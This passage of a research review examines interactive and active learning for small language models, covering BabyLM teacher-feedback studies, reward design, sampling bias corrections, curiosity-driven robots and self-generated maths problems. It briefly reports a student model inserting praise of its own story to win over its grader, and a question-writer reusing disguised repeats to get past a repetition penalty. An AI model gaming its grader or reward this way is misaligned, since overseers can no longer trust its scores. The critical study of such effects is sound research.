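The paper's main claim is that 1 million words of interaction improved storytelling as much as 410 million words of further pretraining. It compares a version of the student that processed 90 million words before practicing storytelling with one that processed 500 million and never practiced. The teacher gave the version that practiced a higher average score, 2.3, apparently out of 9.

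The two amounts in this claim measure different things. The 410 million words are about four and a half more passes through a 90-million-word corpus that the student had already read once. The million words seem to be the teacher's scores, since three scores for each of 331,200 stories make 993,600 numbers. Repeating the 16-word opening for every story would add 5.3 million words. The student also wrote about 20 million words.

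The same Llama model trained the student and graded the result, and nobody checked the final scores against human ratings, so the student may have learned what this particular grader rewards. In the highest-rated story from the 90-million-word student, a character "had never seen a star light thunder escort". The best story from the most experienced student includes praise for itself as a great story, which Mayer Martins and colleagues describe as an appeal to the grader. The version that kept reading was at a disadvantage on this test because it had no practice with the opening or the scoring rules. A fairer comparison would have been with a model that spent the same effort training on good short stories.

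The bonus rewarded longer stories, and the grading instructions also gave low scores to very short ones. But a student that began receiving feedback after reading only 20 million words learned to write longer stories and still scored close to zero. Mayer Martins and colleagues estimate that a student must read between 20 and 50 million words before feedback becomes useful.

Storytelling practice hardly changed the student's grammar. The most experienced student scored 77.52 per cent on BLiMP, a grammar test, before practice and 77.53 per cent after it. The largest change on the BabyLM tests was in entity tracking, which rose from 30.3 to 33.1 per cent. Keeping track of characters in its stories may have helped, but the result comes from one run, and similar models often differ by more than that on this test.

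### Rewards for communicating well

A reward for communication might seem closer to what children experience. In *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards*, Stöpler, Asadli and colleagues (2025) had a student model summarize a passage for a listener model, which answered a question using only the summary. The student received a higher reward if the answer was right. The researchers first checked that the listener did worse with ungrammatical summaries, so the reward carried some information about grammar.

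None of the training runs improved the student's grammar. When the reward was lower for longer summaries, the student left out words such as "the" and "of", and its judgments of grammaticality got worse. A penalty based on how surprising the summary was to the listener prevented this but brought no improvement. A listener can often answer correctly from ungrammatical text, so its answers are a weak test of the student's grammar.

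Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM*, tried several kinds of feedback on a student model that had learned only from conversations between children and caregivers. In one approach, the student trained on pairs of replies to a caregiver, one suitable and one random. In the other, it wrote its own replies and received a reward based on the words they shared with a teacher model's reply, their similarity in meaning to that reply, another model's rating of them, or the probability the teacher assigned to them.

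The last column of the table shows how often a student preferred a child's real reply to a random one. Guessing would score 50 per cent.

| Training | BLiMP | Entity tracking | Real reply preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before feedback | 56.1% | 30.7% | 64.3% |
| Pairs with real replies | 55.6% | 32.7% | 68.4% |
| Pairs with replies by Llama | 55.5% | 31.3% | 64.9% |
| Reward for shared words | 55.1% | 16.2% | 62.0% |
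| Reward for similar meaning | 56.4% | 34.6% | 61.1% |
| Reward from a rating | 55.3% | 36.0% | 60.6% |
| Reward for a probable reply | 55.1% | 34.1% | 63.7% |
| BabyLM organisers' SimPO baseline | 72.2% | 28.1% | 58.1% |

The best BLiMP score, 56.4 per cent, is almost 16 points below the baseline. The gap was there before the student received any feedback, and feedback changed the score by less than a point in either direction. The student was trained on 10 million words of conversation, while the baseline was trained on a varied corpus of 100 million words.

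Only training on the pairs with real replies clearly improved the student's ability to choose the real reply. Padovani and colleagues had prepared those pairs in advance, so the student was a passive learner in that condition. All four rewards for the student's own writing made it slightly worse at this task. Some of these runs were unstable, and the researchers hadn't searched for the best settings, so better-tuned rewards might do more.

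In *Teacher Demonstrations in a BabyLM's Zone of Proximal Development*, Salhan, Gu and colleagues (2025) had a large model rewrite a student model's replies in conversation, then trained the student to prefer the rewritten versions. The student's conversation became more grammatical and cohesive. Adapting the teacher's language to the student's level, as parents do with young children, added little further improvement. Students that had read fewer than 100 million words struggled to keep a conversation going, even when their scores on the usual BabyLM tests were competitive.

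### The end of the interaction track

The 2025 track received ten models from four participants. In their summary of the results, Charpentier and colleagues write that interaction with teachers "can yield high-quality language models" and list reinforcement learning with a teacher among the especially effective approaches. But they also say that interaction is not yet as effective as training on ordinary text.

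The scores support the more cautious statement. The storytelling model averaged 37.6 overall, just above the SimPO baseline at 37.3. Both interactive models beat the 36.2 scored by a GPT-2 model with the same architecture that learned only by reading. The best of the organisers' models in the standard 100-million-word track scored 43.5, but much of its lead comes from its stronger GPT-BERT design.

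But little of the winner's lead over the ordinary GPT-2 came from its teacher. Averaged the same way, the results that Mayer Martins and colleagues published give their student a score of about 37.3 before it wrote any stories. Interaction added roughly 0.3 points, mainly in entity tracking. The other 1.1 points of the lead came from ordinary pretraining with different settings.

In 2026 the organisers merged the interaction track into the standard ones because, according to Gul and colleagues, it had too few entries and none of them outperformed the models in the standard track. Entrants may still use a teacher, but their models now compete directly with models trained without one.

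### Rewards modeled on real caregivers

In *Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?*, Liu, Schweitzer and Fourtassi (2026) replaced the artificial teacher with small reward models trained on transcripts of caregivers' conversations with children. Each reward model learned to predict how strongly a caregiver would respond in a particular way to what a child had said. It then scored sentences written by a small GPT-2 student that had been trained on up to 10 million words of caregivers' speech.

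The table shows how much each reward changed the chance that the student wrote a grammatical sentence, in percentage points. A separate model judged the sentences, and the analysis adjusted for their length.

| What the caregiver does | After 1 million words | After 10 million words |
|---|---|---|
| Reuses the child's sentence structure | +7.7 | +6.0 |
| Doesn't need to ask "what?" | +5.0 | +3.1 |
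| Acknowledges with "okay" or "yeah" | +1.7 | +1.7 |
| Stays close to the child's meaning | −9.2 | −6.1 |
| Responds warmly | −3.8 | −3.1 |

The effect of acknowledgments is too small to distinguish from zero. Reuse probably works because adults more readily repeat well-formed structures. If a child says "I eat" and the mother answers "Mommy eats too", she has confirmed the pattern without meaning to teach it. Replies that stay close to the child's meaning may have the opposite effect because adults often give them when rephrasing a mistake. A student rewarded for drawing such replies would learn to make the mistake.

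None of these rewards reliably improved scores on BLiMP or on a similar test that uses children's vocabulary. The students may have learned to write safer sentences without learning more grammar. The student rewarded for reused structures, for example, wrote "he is a turtle" and "i am a monkey". Liu and colleagues point out that the tests cover few of the mistakes children make when they speak, so they could also have missed a real improvement. A reward trained on the test sentences did raise the scores, so the method can raise them if the signal is precise enough.

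Other studies use large models that already know the language. In *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (2026), a student model revised its wrong answers to maths, programming and language puzzles after a teacher's comments. The choice of student model affected the improvement far more than the choice of teacher. *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (2026) presents a way to train models to use feedback, by rewarding them for solving problems after a teacher has commented on their failed attempts. Both studies fit the pattern in small models, where students with too little language gained almost nothing from a teacher.

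### Counting the teacher's training text

A teacher makes sample efficiency harder to define because its replies draw on everything it has learned. The table compares the two students behind the claim about 410 million words. The last row shows how much text Meta trained Llama 3 on.

| Count | Student with a teacher | Student that kept reading |
|---|---|---|
| Different words in its corpus | 90 million | 90 million |
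| Words of the corpus processed, with repeats | 90 million | 500 million |
| Scores received | 1 million | 0 |
| Words written | 20 million | 0 |
| Graphics processor hours | about 21 | about 4 |
| Words in the teacher's own training | 11.5 trillion | 0 |

The student with a teacher did better only on the number of words processed, which was 410 million fewer. If the teacher's text counts in full, it is about 28,000 times larger than that reduction. Many students can share a teacher, but about 28,000 of them would each need the same reduction to offset the teacher's text.

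The storytelling method looks very efficient when measured, as ter Hoeve and colleagues do, by the number of bits sent to the student. A score from 0 to 3 carries at most 2 bits, so all the scores together carry at most about 2 million bits, or a quarter of a megabyte. The scores are useful only because Llama can already tell a better story from a worse one. Stöpler and colleagues acknowledge that learning from a fully trained listener is a form of distillation, the transfer of what one model has learned to another.

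BabyLM's 2026 rules limit the number of scores and count a teacher's replies toward the word total, but they count the teacher's training text only if the student receives the teacher's full probabilities for each word. This is workable for a competition, but it lets an entrant benefit from trillions of words that aren't in the total.

Whether to count the teacher's training data depends on the goal. A developer who wants a small English model can use the existing Llama model as a teacher and compare only the computation. For a language with 10 million words of text and no capable model, the difficulty is getting enough data to train a teacher. Ma and colleagues come closer to avoiding outside data, because their teacher seems to have learned from the same corpus as the student. If so, counting the teacher's training would add repeated readings but no new text. Their Llama 2 scoring model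 still brought in outside knowledge, and replacing it with one trained on the student's corpus would show how much of the gain depends on that knowledge.

People who leave the teacher's training text out of a student model's word count usually argue that nobody adds the words a mother has heard in her life to her child's count. This is a fair rule for counting, since both learners receive only the replies, but the two teachers have learned from very different numbers of words. A parent who hears 2 to 7 million words a year has heard between 60 and 210 million by age 30. Even if we added all of these to the child's count, the total would be a few hundred million words, tens of thousands of times fewer than Llama was trained on.

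Parents also give a different kind of feedback. They rarely correct grammar explicitly, as Liu and colleagues note, and their replies depend on pronunciation, the situation and what the child seems to want. They don't score every utterance for readability. A child who told 100 stories a day would need nine years to tell 331,200. Ma and colleagues similarly warn against applying their results to children, because children get demonstrations much less often than the student model did.

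## How choosing its own data changes what a learner learns

A student model that never writes a long question gets no feedback on long questions, so it is no more likely to write one next time. Every active learner picks examples based on what it already knows, and those examples then determine what it learns next. Its data can therefore drift far from a fair sample of the text, whereas a passive learner keeps getting a fair sample however badly it is doing.

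### Correcting a skewed sample

Suppose nine in ten sentences in a corpus use a common construction, such as "the dog chased the cat", and one in ten uses a rare one, such as "it was the cat that the dog chased". To get more practice with the rare construction, a learner picks equal numbers of each. If it then estimates frequencies from the sentences it picked, it will give the rare construction a probability of one half. When it predicts which construction comes next in the corpus, its surprisal will average 1 bit per sentence, compared with 0.47 bits for a learner that knows the true frequencies.

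The learner can correct this by weighting each sentence by its construction's share of the corpus divided by that construction's share of the sample. The weight is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for common sentences and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for rare ones. In a sample of 1,000, the 500 common sentences then count as 900 and the 500 rare ones as 100. The rare construction influences training as much in total as it would in a random sample, but through 500 different sentences instead of 100.

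Weighting makes estimates about the whole corpus noisier, because the peculiarities of each common sentence now count almost double. The 1,000 weighted sentences will give estimates roughly as noisy as those from 610 randomly chosen sentences. *On the reusability of samples in active learning* (2022) describes this extra variance, and adds that the unweighted selection is still skewed. Someone who reuses the 1,000 sentences without the weights will therefore inherit the first learner's bias.

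Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, derive exact weights for a learner that picks from a fixed pool without replacement:

v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) · (1/((N − m + 1) · q) − 1)

Here N is the size of the pool, M is the number of items the learner picks, and q is the probability of its m-th pick. If the pool has 1,000 sentences and the learner picks 100, half of them rare, the weight of its first pick is 1.72 for a common sentence and 0.28 for a rare one. The weights get closer to 1 as the learner picks more of the pool, because there is no skew to correct once it has picked everything.

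Weighting cannot correct for a sentence that the learner had no chance of picking, so Farquhar and colleagues suggest picking at random some of the time. If one pick in ten is random, every sentence keeps at least a tenth of the chance it would have under purely random selection.

Correcting the skew with weights doesn't always produce a better model. When Farquhar and colleagues fitted a straight line to actively chosen points, unusual points pulled the line away from the bulk of the data, and the weights largely fixed this. But the weights made a neural network slightly less accurate at recognizing handwritten digits. Such a network fits its training examples too closely, so its error on them is lower than its error on new examples. Active selection favors difficult examples, which raises the training error. The two biases partly cancel out, so removing only one can make the model worse.

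Farquhar and colleagues recommend correcting the skew when a model is too simple to fit all its data, or when the chosen examples are used to test the model rather than train it. For example, testing a text model only on the passages that are hardest for it would underestimate its ability.

Over-sampling can also be desirable. A learner that has to judge whether rare constructions are grammatical needs many examples of them, and overestimating how often people use them may not matter. But a learner that has to predict ordinary text, or predict which words will surprise human readers, needs the true frequencies.

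### Stages that nobody scheduled

The loop can also put a learner's practice in a useful order. In the Playground experiment, Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner put a dog-like Sony robot on a baby's play mat with one toy it could bite and another it could swat. The robot chose the actions it expected to produce the most learning progress, but it had no information about which action suited which toy.

Oudeyer and Smith (2016), in *How Evolution May Work Through Curiosity-Driven Developmental Process*, describe a version in which the robot could also make sounds. A second robot imitated any sound the learner made while looking at it. The learner typically went through this sequence:

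1. It combined movements at random.
2. It tried one kind of action at a time, in all directions.
3. It aimed actions at objects but often mismatched them, for example by making sounds at a toy elephant or trying to swat the other robot, which was out of reach.
4. It bit the elephant, then swatted the hanging toy, then made sounds at the robot that answered.

By the end, it had learned all these skills. Oudeyer and Smith conclude that infants could in principle begin to explore speech out of general curiosity, without an inborn drive specific to language.

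The designers supplied much of what produced this order, although they did not program the order itself. The robot started with ready-made actions and with sensors that detected an object in view or in its mouth. The mat had a suitable object for each action, and the partner always answered. The actions also differed in complexity. In the version without sound, looking in a direction required two settings, biting required three and swatting required four, and the robot usually concentrated on them in that order. The order might have changed if the actions had been designed differently.

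A run on the physical robot took nearly a day, so the researchers built a simulation from several thousand recorded actions and ran it 200 times. In 34 per cent of runs, the robot went through the full sequence of looking around, then biting and swatting the wrong toys, then biting and swatting the right ones. It learned to bite the right toy regularly in every run, and to swat the right one in 78 per cent. Oudeyer and Smith say that chance choices and small physical differences can lead robots with identical starting settings to develop in different orders and settle into different stable patterns.

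They also discuss a 2014 model by Moulin-Frier, Nguyen and Oudeyer that applies the same idea to a simulated human vocal tract. The learner chose a target sound, tried to produce it and compared the result with the target. It favored targets on which its accuracy was improving. Each attempt lasted 0.8 seconds and consisted of two commands for the jaw, tongue, lips and voice. The table compares infants with one run of the model in which the stages were especially clear.

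| Infants | Simulated learner |
|---|---|
| Squeals and growls, up to about 3 months | Mostly silence or sounds with a silent part, for 30,000 attempts |
| Vowel-like sounds, from 3 to 7 months | Mostly sounds with a silent part, up to 150,000 attempts |
| Babbled syllables, from about 7 months | Mostly sounds with voice in both parts, after 150,000 attempts |

Most of the nine runs followed this general order, but the timing varied widely. Some learners returned to earlier sounds, partly because they had forgotten how to make them. The researchers drew the boundaries between stages by eye.

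Silence came first because the simulated vocal tract made no sound in its resting position, and the learner's first attempts stayed close to that position. The later stages depended more on what the learner could improve. A silent part needs no control of the vocal tract's resonances, so the learner has about twice as much to learn for a sound voiced in both parts as for one with a silent part.

In a second experiment, the learner could also imitate two adult sounds. At first, imitation brought no progress because the sounds were too far from anything the learner could produce. The learner began to imitate them often only after a long period of practicing on its own, and did so less once it could reproduce them. Learners that heard different adult sounds started out alike and diverged later. Infants' babbling similarly begins to reflect the language around them at about 10 months. The model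 assumes that the learner can copy adult sounds exactly, but a baby's vocal tract produces different resonances from an adult's.

As with the U-shaped learning curve in Tinker's robots, a resemblance to infants doesn't prove that the cause is the same. The stages also don't show that learning was efficient, since a fixed schedule might have taught the same sounds with fewer attempts.

### When informative-looking examples mislead

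A learner that looks for informative examples can end up with ones it can't use. Karamcheti and colleagues found this with questions about photographs, where active learning was no better than random selection. To find out why, they trained a model on an entire pool of questions and tracked its confidence in each correct answer during training. Its confidence started low and stayed low for 25 to 30 per cent of the questions. The active learning methods picked many of these hard questions early and concentrated on easier ones only when few hard ones were left.

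The researchers then removed the questions with the lowest product of average confidence and variability. When they removed half the pool, active learning was up to two or three times as sample-efficient as random selection. Removing a quarter helped less, and removing a tenth helped even less.

Outliers may not explain all of this gain. They made up at most 30 per cent of the pool, so the discarded half must have contained many other questions. Some were probably very easy, because a question the model always answers correctly has almost no variability, so its product is also low. The method needs every answer in advance, so it isn't a practical remedy. Karamcheti and colleagues propose training a separate program to recognize unlearnable questions between rounds of selection, but they didn't test this.

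A plausible rule for choosing data can fail even when outliers aren't the problem. Tomaszewski (2026), in *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*, studied small simulated networks with 24 parts. The system switched off its own parts, measured how much its output changed, and trained a second model to predict the effect of switching off pairs it hadn't tried. The effects of single parts aren't enough to predict the effect of a pair, because if two parts do the same job, removing either one changes little but removing both changes a lot.

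Every system tested all 24 single parts and then between 4 and 56 pairs. With randomly chosen pairs, the average prediction error over 30 runs fell from 0.0335 after 4 pairs to 0.0148 after 56. Tomaszewski compared this with an "informed" rule that favored pairs with similar connections, correlated activity and large individual effects. The rule did no better than random choice. The area under its error curve was 0.00709 larger on average, and it often did worse when only a few pairs were tested, which is when good choices should matter most.

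Tomaszewski suggests that the favored pairs gave the predictor a distorted picture of pairs in general. Reweighting the selected pairs could not easily have corrected this, because the rule took the top-ranked pairs, and under a small budget most pairs had almost no chance of selection. Chance already determined 15 per cent of each pair's score, but that was not enough randomness to fix the problem. The rule set its ranking in advance and did not update it with the results of pairs already tested. The experiment is therefore a warning about fixed ideas of what is informative, but it doesn't test a learner that adapts its choices to what it finds.

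Larger amounts of random data can help. On difficult terrain, PATH's random routes followed by active selection did better than either phase alone.

### Skills that drop out of practice

When a learner stops practicing a skill, it also stops measuring how well it performs that skill. Suppose a sampler weights each task by p(1 − p), where p is the robot's recorded success rate, and the robot has just succeeded at every attempt to open a drawer. The drawer task now has a weight of zero, so the sampler never picks it again. If practice with cups then makes the robot worse at opening drawers, its recorded success rate for drawers will stay at 100 per cent.

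Random practice gives the learner a chance to notice that it has got worse at a task. If a tenth of attempts are assigned at random across 100 tasks, each task comes up on average at least once every 1,000 attempts. If the robot's true success rate on the drawer task has dropped to 50 per cent, its first recorded failure will come after about 2,000 attempts. The Minecraft sampler that tracked both gains and losses relied on occasional random attempts to detect the losses.

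In replay, the program stores old examples and keeps mixing them into new training batches, whether or not a failure has occurred. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a language model that wrote its own maths problems. In each round, 30 per cent of the problems for the solver came from earlier rounds. The model's average maths score was 52.6 with replay and 51.2 without it. This is a modest effect, based on one reported score for each version. The stored answers came from the model's own votes, so replay repeated any mistakes in them.

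### Early judgments that stick

A learner can also give up on a task because of bad luck. If it drops every task it fails five times in a row, it will drop about a third of the tasks where its true success rate is 20 per cent. It won't discover the error, because it makes no more attempts. If it later gives each dropped task two more trials of five attempts, only about 1 in 9 of them will remain dropped.

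An early choice of data can also be right at first but wrong later. Dang, Just and Jia (*Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning*, 2026) trained student language models on worked answers to maths problems. Two larger models had written several answers to each problem. One version of each student trained on the answers it had given the highest probability before training (the familiar ones), and another on those it had given the lowest. The table shows average scores across ten tests for three of the students.

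| Student's weights | Familiar, one pass | Unfamiliar, one pass | Familiar, five passes | Unfamiliar, five passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 21.8 | 13.3 | 23.4 | 15.6 |
| 7 billion | 45.9 | 38.3 | 47.5 | 48.5 |
| 8 billion | 68.6 | 64.7 | 69.6 | 71.1 |

After one pass, all three students did better with familiar answers. After five passes, the two larger students did slightly better with unfamiliar ones. The smallest student never did as well with unfamiliar answers as with familiar ones, and in one example it repeated the question and then kept repeating a wrong answer.

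A large student that compared the two kinds of answer early in training would therefore have chosen the familiar ones and ended up slightly worse. The final leads are small, at 1.0 and 1.5 points, and each score comes from whichever saved copy of the model did best on that test. The student could correct its choice by repeating the comparison as training continues. Dang and colleagues selected all the answers before training, so they didn't test whether starting with familiar answers and then switching would help.

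### Running out of new problems

Models that write their own problems can start to repeat themselves. In R-Zero, where one copy of a model wrote maths questions for another, the voted answers became less accurate from round to round. Li and colleagues found that the questions also became less varied. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model they used as a judge, classified 71 per cent of R-Zero's new questions as repeats of earlier ones, and later 84 per cent. After five rounds, the average maths score had dropped to 42.9, almost back to its starting level of 42.6.

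R-Zero did have a penalty for repetition, but it compared only the wording of questions in the same batch. The question-writer could therefore reuse questions from earlier rounds, or turn a puzzle about chickens and rabbits into the same puzzle about cars and wheels. R-Diverse compares the steps needed to solve each question:

1. A coding model translates the question into a short Python program with neutral names for its variables.
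2. Another model turns the program into a list of numbers, so that similar programs get similar lists.
3. The training program compares this list with those of questions stored from earlier rounds, and reduces the question-writer's reward if they are too similar.

The penalty in step 3 is

½ · max(0, s_nearest − 0.5) + ½ · max(0, s_average − 0.25)

Here s_nearest is the similarity to the closest stored question, and s_average is the average similarity to all of them. If these are 0.9 and 0.45, the penalty is 0.3, which removes more than half of the 0.5 reward for a question of ideal difficulty.

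With R-Diverse, the score rose in every round and reached 52.6 after five. It was 49.6 without the memory of earlier rounds and 50.5 without the comparison of solution steps. R-Diverse still took its answers from votes, so repetition was probably a major cause of R-Zero's decline. But GPT-4o classified 53 per cent of R-Diverse's questions as repeats in the last round, compared with 59 per cent at the start.

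Variety can also disappear when a model trains on ordinary text written by an earlier model. Suppose a construction occurs once in 1,000 sentences, and a model that has learned this frequency writes 1,000 sentences for its successor. There is a 37 per cent chance that none of them contains the construction, in which case the successor can't learn it or pass it on. Researchers call this loss model collapse, and Li and colleagues cite a 2024 paper on it by Shumailov and colleagues. Adding human text to every generation would give the construction a chance to return. Li and colleagues tested only self-made problems, so their results don't show how much human text a model would need.

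Varied problems can still be wrong, so these systems also need an outside check. The strongest evidence for this is the experiment by Pu and colleagues, in which accuracy fell below 1 per cent when nothing filtered out invalid programs. A language learner would need outside help even to measure variety. R-Diverse can detect a disguised repeat because a maths question can be translated into code. But "The cat sat on the mat" and "the dog lay on the rug" give practice with the same grammar in different words, and a program would already need some information about English grammar to count them as a repeat.
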